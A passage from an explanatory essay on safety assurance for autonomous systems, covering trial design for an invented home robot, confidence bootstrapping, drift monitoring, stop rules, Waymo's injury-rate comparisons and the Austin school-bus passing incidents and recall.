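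A hundred homes may also be too few, however long the trial lasts. Repeated results from the same home may not be independent, as with the army's repeated routes. The trial may therefore provide only 100 independent results, and 3,000 homes in the full fleet could have a problem that it missed. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that after a long run of successes, treating tests as independent can give the most optimistic answer that an assessor's beliefs allow. A trial in 1,000 homes for 30 days would collect the same number of hours from a much wider range of houses, but it would miss later changes in each home, such as a Christmas tree going up or a baby learning to crawl. If it can afford to, the company should use more homes and keep some of them in the trial for the whole year.

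### Releasing the robot in stages

Even good tests leave some doubt about whether they were right. In an example from Strigini (2025), engineers are 90% sure that the probability of an accident on each mission is one in 10 million, but if they are wrong it could be one in 100. The overall probability is then about one in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% doubt. Strigini argues that safe, uneventful operation under strict monitoring can justifiably reduce this doubt.

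A staged release lets the company gain such experience while few people are exposed. It might begin with 100 homes, with the robot moving slowly on one floor and an adult present. The company would then add more homes, unsupervised use and stairs, preferably one at a time so that engineers can tell which change caused a new problem.

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) worked out how fast such an expansion can go. They call the method "confidence bootstrapping" because a little initial confidence justifies a little use, which may justify more confidence and more use. They ask how likely the system is to get through a stated amount of future use without a mishap, instead of trying to prove a tiny failure rate. The "confidence horizon" is the amount of use for which this probability stays high enough.

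Let P be the assessor's initial confidence that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. The method is a form of conservative Bayesian inference, so it assumes the worst about the remaining 1 − P. In the worst case, a fault is rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear soon. Let x be the chance that a faulty system would have survived its past use, and let k be future use divided by past use. The chance of a mishap is then

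(1 − P)(x − x^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P)x),

and the assessor uses the value of x that makes this largest. If P is 90% and k is 5, the worst x is about 0.7 and the chance of a mishap is 6%.

Bishop and colleagues calculated the initial confidence needed for different horizons. The last column assumes that the fleet grows at a constant rate.

| Future use, as a multiple of past use | Initial confidence needed for a 95% chance of no mishap | Needed for a 99% chance | Future time, as a multiple of past time |
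|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 86% | 0.1 |
| 1 | 82% | 96% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 90% | 98% | 1 |
| 5 | 92% | 98% | 1.45 |
| 100 | 95% | 99% | 9 |

The horizon lasts fewer months when a fleet is growing because the fleet uses up the hours faster. When a company adds robots at a constant rate, total use grows with the square of time, so k + 1 times the use takes only √(k + 1) times as long. In one of the paper's examples, a company runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month, which cuts the horizon to 10 months. If the company adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months.

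For the invented robot, suppose an assessor is 92% confident that it has no fault that would seriously injure anyone. After 30,000 trial hours without a serious injury, the horizon is five times that, or 150,000 hours. All 100,000 homes would use this up in a day and a half, but 5,000 homes would take a month. If nobody is seriously injured in that month, the total reaches 180,000 hours and the next horizon is 900,000, enough for 30,000 homes for a month. After a second month without a serious injury, the company could supply all 100,000, with a horizon of 54 days.

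The 92% is hard to justify. Bishop and colleagues think a high figure is plausible for simple machines in protected places, such as a self-driving crane in a factory, but not for cars sold to millions of people. A home robot that works around children is probably more like the car. For complex systems, the assessor can instead use confidence that the failure rate is below some very low limit. This works for a short early period, during which a rate that low would add almost nothing to the risk.

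A single mishap also removes all the confidence this method provides, because it proves that the system has a fault. That is a sensible response to a serious injury in the first month, but the method can't be used for broken crockery, which is bound to happen sometimes. The calculation assumes that neither the product nor its use changes. After an update, the company has to show that the new version is no worse before it can count the old version's hours.

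### Updating the case and deciding when to stop

Field data is useful only if somebody compares it with the assurance case. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) links each important claim or protection to a safety indicator, which consists of a quantity to measure, a threshold, and the amount of use over which to measure it. Its example is an aircraft that taxis by itself. If the aircraft may run off the side of the runway at most once in a million taxi operations, and a tenth of operations take place at dusk on a wet runway with poor visibility, the indicator for those conditions covers 100,000 operations.

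They want to catch "practical drift", the gradual loss of safety margins when nothing seems to go wrong. The home robot's engineers might let it move slightly faster near people so that it finishes sooner. If no accident follows, they might raise the speed again. The injury count would stay at zero while the robot's stopping distance grew, so the company also needs to monitor that distance.

Counting how often a protection acts can give a much earlier warning than counting injuries. If the drop sensor prevents 95% of the falls that the navigation software would have caused, it acts about 19 times for every fall, so the company could discover a navigation problem before any robot fell. It would still have to check which interventions were necessary because, as Salako and Muhammad point out, a safe outcome after a car brakes doesn't show that it needed to brake.

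Separating the data by situation also helps, because a rise in failures on stairs could go unnoticed in an average dominated by open floors. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes this for machine-learning components, with a failure probability for each situation that assessors update as evidence arrives.

The company should write down what would make it stop before the release begins, when it has less to lose by being strict. A plan for the invented robot might include these rules:

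| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| Someone needs a doctor | Stop every robot with that software until engineers know the cause |
| The drop sensor acts more than once in 10,000 hours | Keep all robots away from stairs |
| Owners press the stop button twice as often after an update | Return to the previous version |
| More than 5% of robots stop reporting | Add no more homes |
| A failure occurs in a situation missing from the list | Add no more homes until engineers have tested that situation |

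### Waymo's record, city by city

Self-driving cars are the best public example of a staged release. Alphabet's Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its cars had covered about 800,000 miles in Austin, Texas, by January 2025, according to InsideEVs, and 10.7 million by the end of that year, according to Waymo. In September 2025, Waymo still considered its mileage in Atlanta too low to compare with human drivers (Waymo, 2025).

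Waymo now publishes comparisons for five areas, with data through June 2026. These are the rates for crashes in which anyone was reported injured, whoever was at fault.

| Area | Miles without a driver | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
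| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with the federal regulator. The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to police.

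This is a careful method, and Waymo publishes the data so that others can check it. But Waymo did the analysis, the method doesn't adjust for time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (October 2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. It reports results that point the same way as Waymo's, although it can't establish crash rates.

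The evidence is thinner for rarer harms. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as human drivers, there would still be about a 15% chance of seeing none. Waymo says it has too few miles to compare deaths separately.

Waymo's injury rate is about 50% higher in Los Angeles than in Phoenix, so a prediction for Los Angeles based on the Phoenix rate would have been too low. The cars still did much better than human drivers in both cities.

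### The school buses in Austin

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses. In an early case in Atlanta, a car stopped and then drove around the front of the bus, near children getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October. By then, according to NHTSA, Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles.

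Most of those miles were no evidence about the fault, because they were driven before the update that introduced it. In its recall report (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025), Waymo traces the problem to a software release of 20 August 2025. The cars were already programmed to move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how they predicted the behavior of other road users. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on.

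Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September, and Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October and installed a correction in stages between 5 and 17 November. In December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, formally reporting the defect it had already tried to correct. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

Cameras on Austin's school buses kept recording Waymo cars passing illegally, so the school district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the cars obeyed the law. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused, saying its recent fixes were sufficient. By late January 2026, the district had documented 23 incidents, some of them after those fixes, according to Education Week (2026).

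At least one later incident had a different cause. On 12 January, a car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a human remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while children were boarding. The NTSB, the federal accident investigation agency, gives this preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Correcting the software's predictions would not have prevented this, because the remote assistant made the mistake.

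In November 2026, NHTSA opened another investigation into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

Waymo's general record and the school's complaint can both be right, because a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone does not add to the injury rate. In Austin, that rate is 84% below the human benchmark. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) covered the first detailed safety figures for Austin in December 2025, the month of the recall, and those figures looked good but could not have revealed the problem with passing buses.

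The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* reports that Waymo cited its low rate of pedestrian injuries when journalists asked about the buses. That rate is good evidence about pedestrian safety in general. To show that its cars were safe around school buses, Waymo would need to publish how many stopped buses they met and how many they passed illegally, alongside the same figures for human drivers. The human figures might well be poor, since five other vehicles passed the same bus as a Waymo car on 12 January.

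The staged release worked well in some respects, because monitoring detected the problem, engineers found a cause within weeks, and they introduced the correction gradually. But Waymo either had no rule for withdrawing its cars from situations where they kept failing, or didn't follow it here. Pausing during school runs would have affected only a small part of the service and let Waymo keep collecting evidence everywhere else.

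### Is this testing on the public?

The school district's lawyer objected that Waymo could not be allowed to "continue endangering our students while it attempts to implement a fix". Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that one car passed a bus while a student was still in the road. Unlike Waymo's passengers, the students had not chosen to use its cars.

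Waymo's general reply is that waiting for perfection also leads to deaths. It cites a RAND Corporation study, which found that releasing self-driving cars when they are only slightly better than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. This argument is strong for a car that replaces a more dangerous driver, but much weaker for a robot vacuum cleaner, because the broom it replaces poses little danger. It also doesn't justify continuing to operate the cars in the one situation where they are failing.

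A better defence of staged release is that laboratory work cannot remove all doubt, so the first customers of any new product are partly testing it. Selling to 100,000 homes at once would expose far more people to any undiscovered fault. But people may reasonably find it hard to accept being part of the test. Strigini (2023) observes that the public may accept that "safe" means a low probability of accidents, yet be uneasy about not knowing that probability.

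The company can meet part of the objection by telling the first households that they are in a trial, publishing its rules for stopping, and paying for any harm. But it can't get consent from a baby, so it might begin in homes without small children. The robot could run in those homes for years, as it did in the army, without producing any evidence about small children. After the tests with dummies, the company would have to arrange sessions in family homes, with the parents' agreement and a trained supervisor holding a stop button. As with the soldiers, it would need to record every time the supervisor pressed the button.
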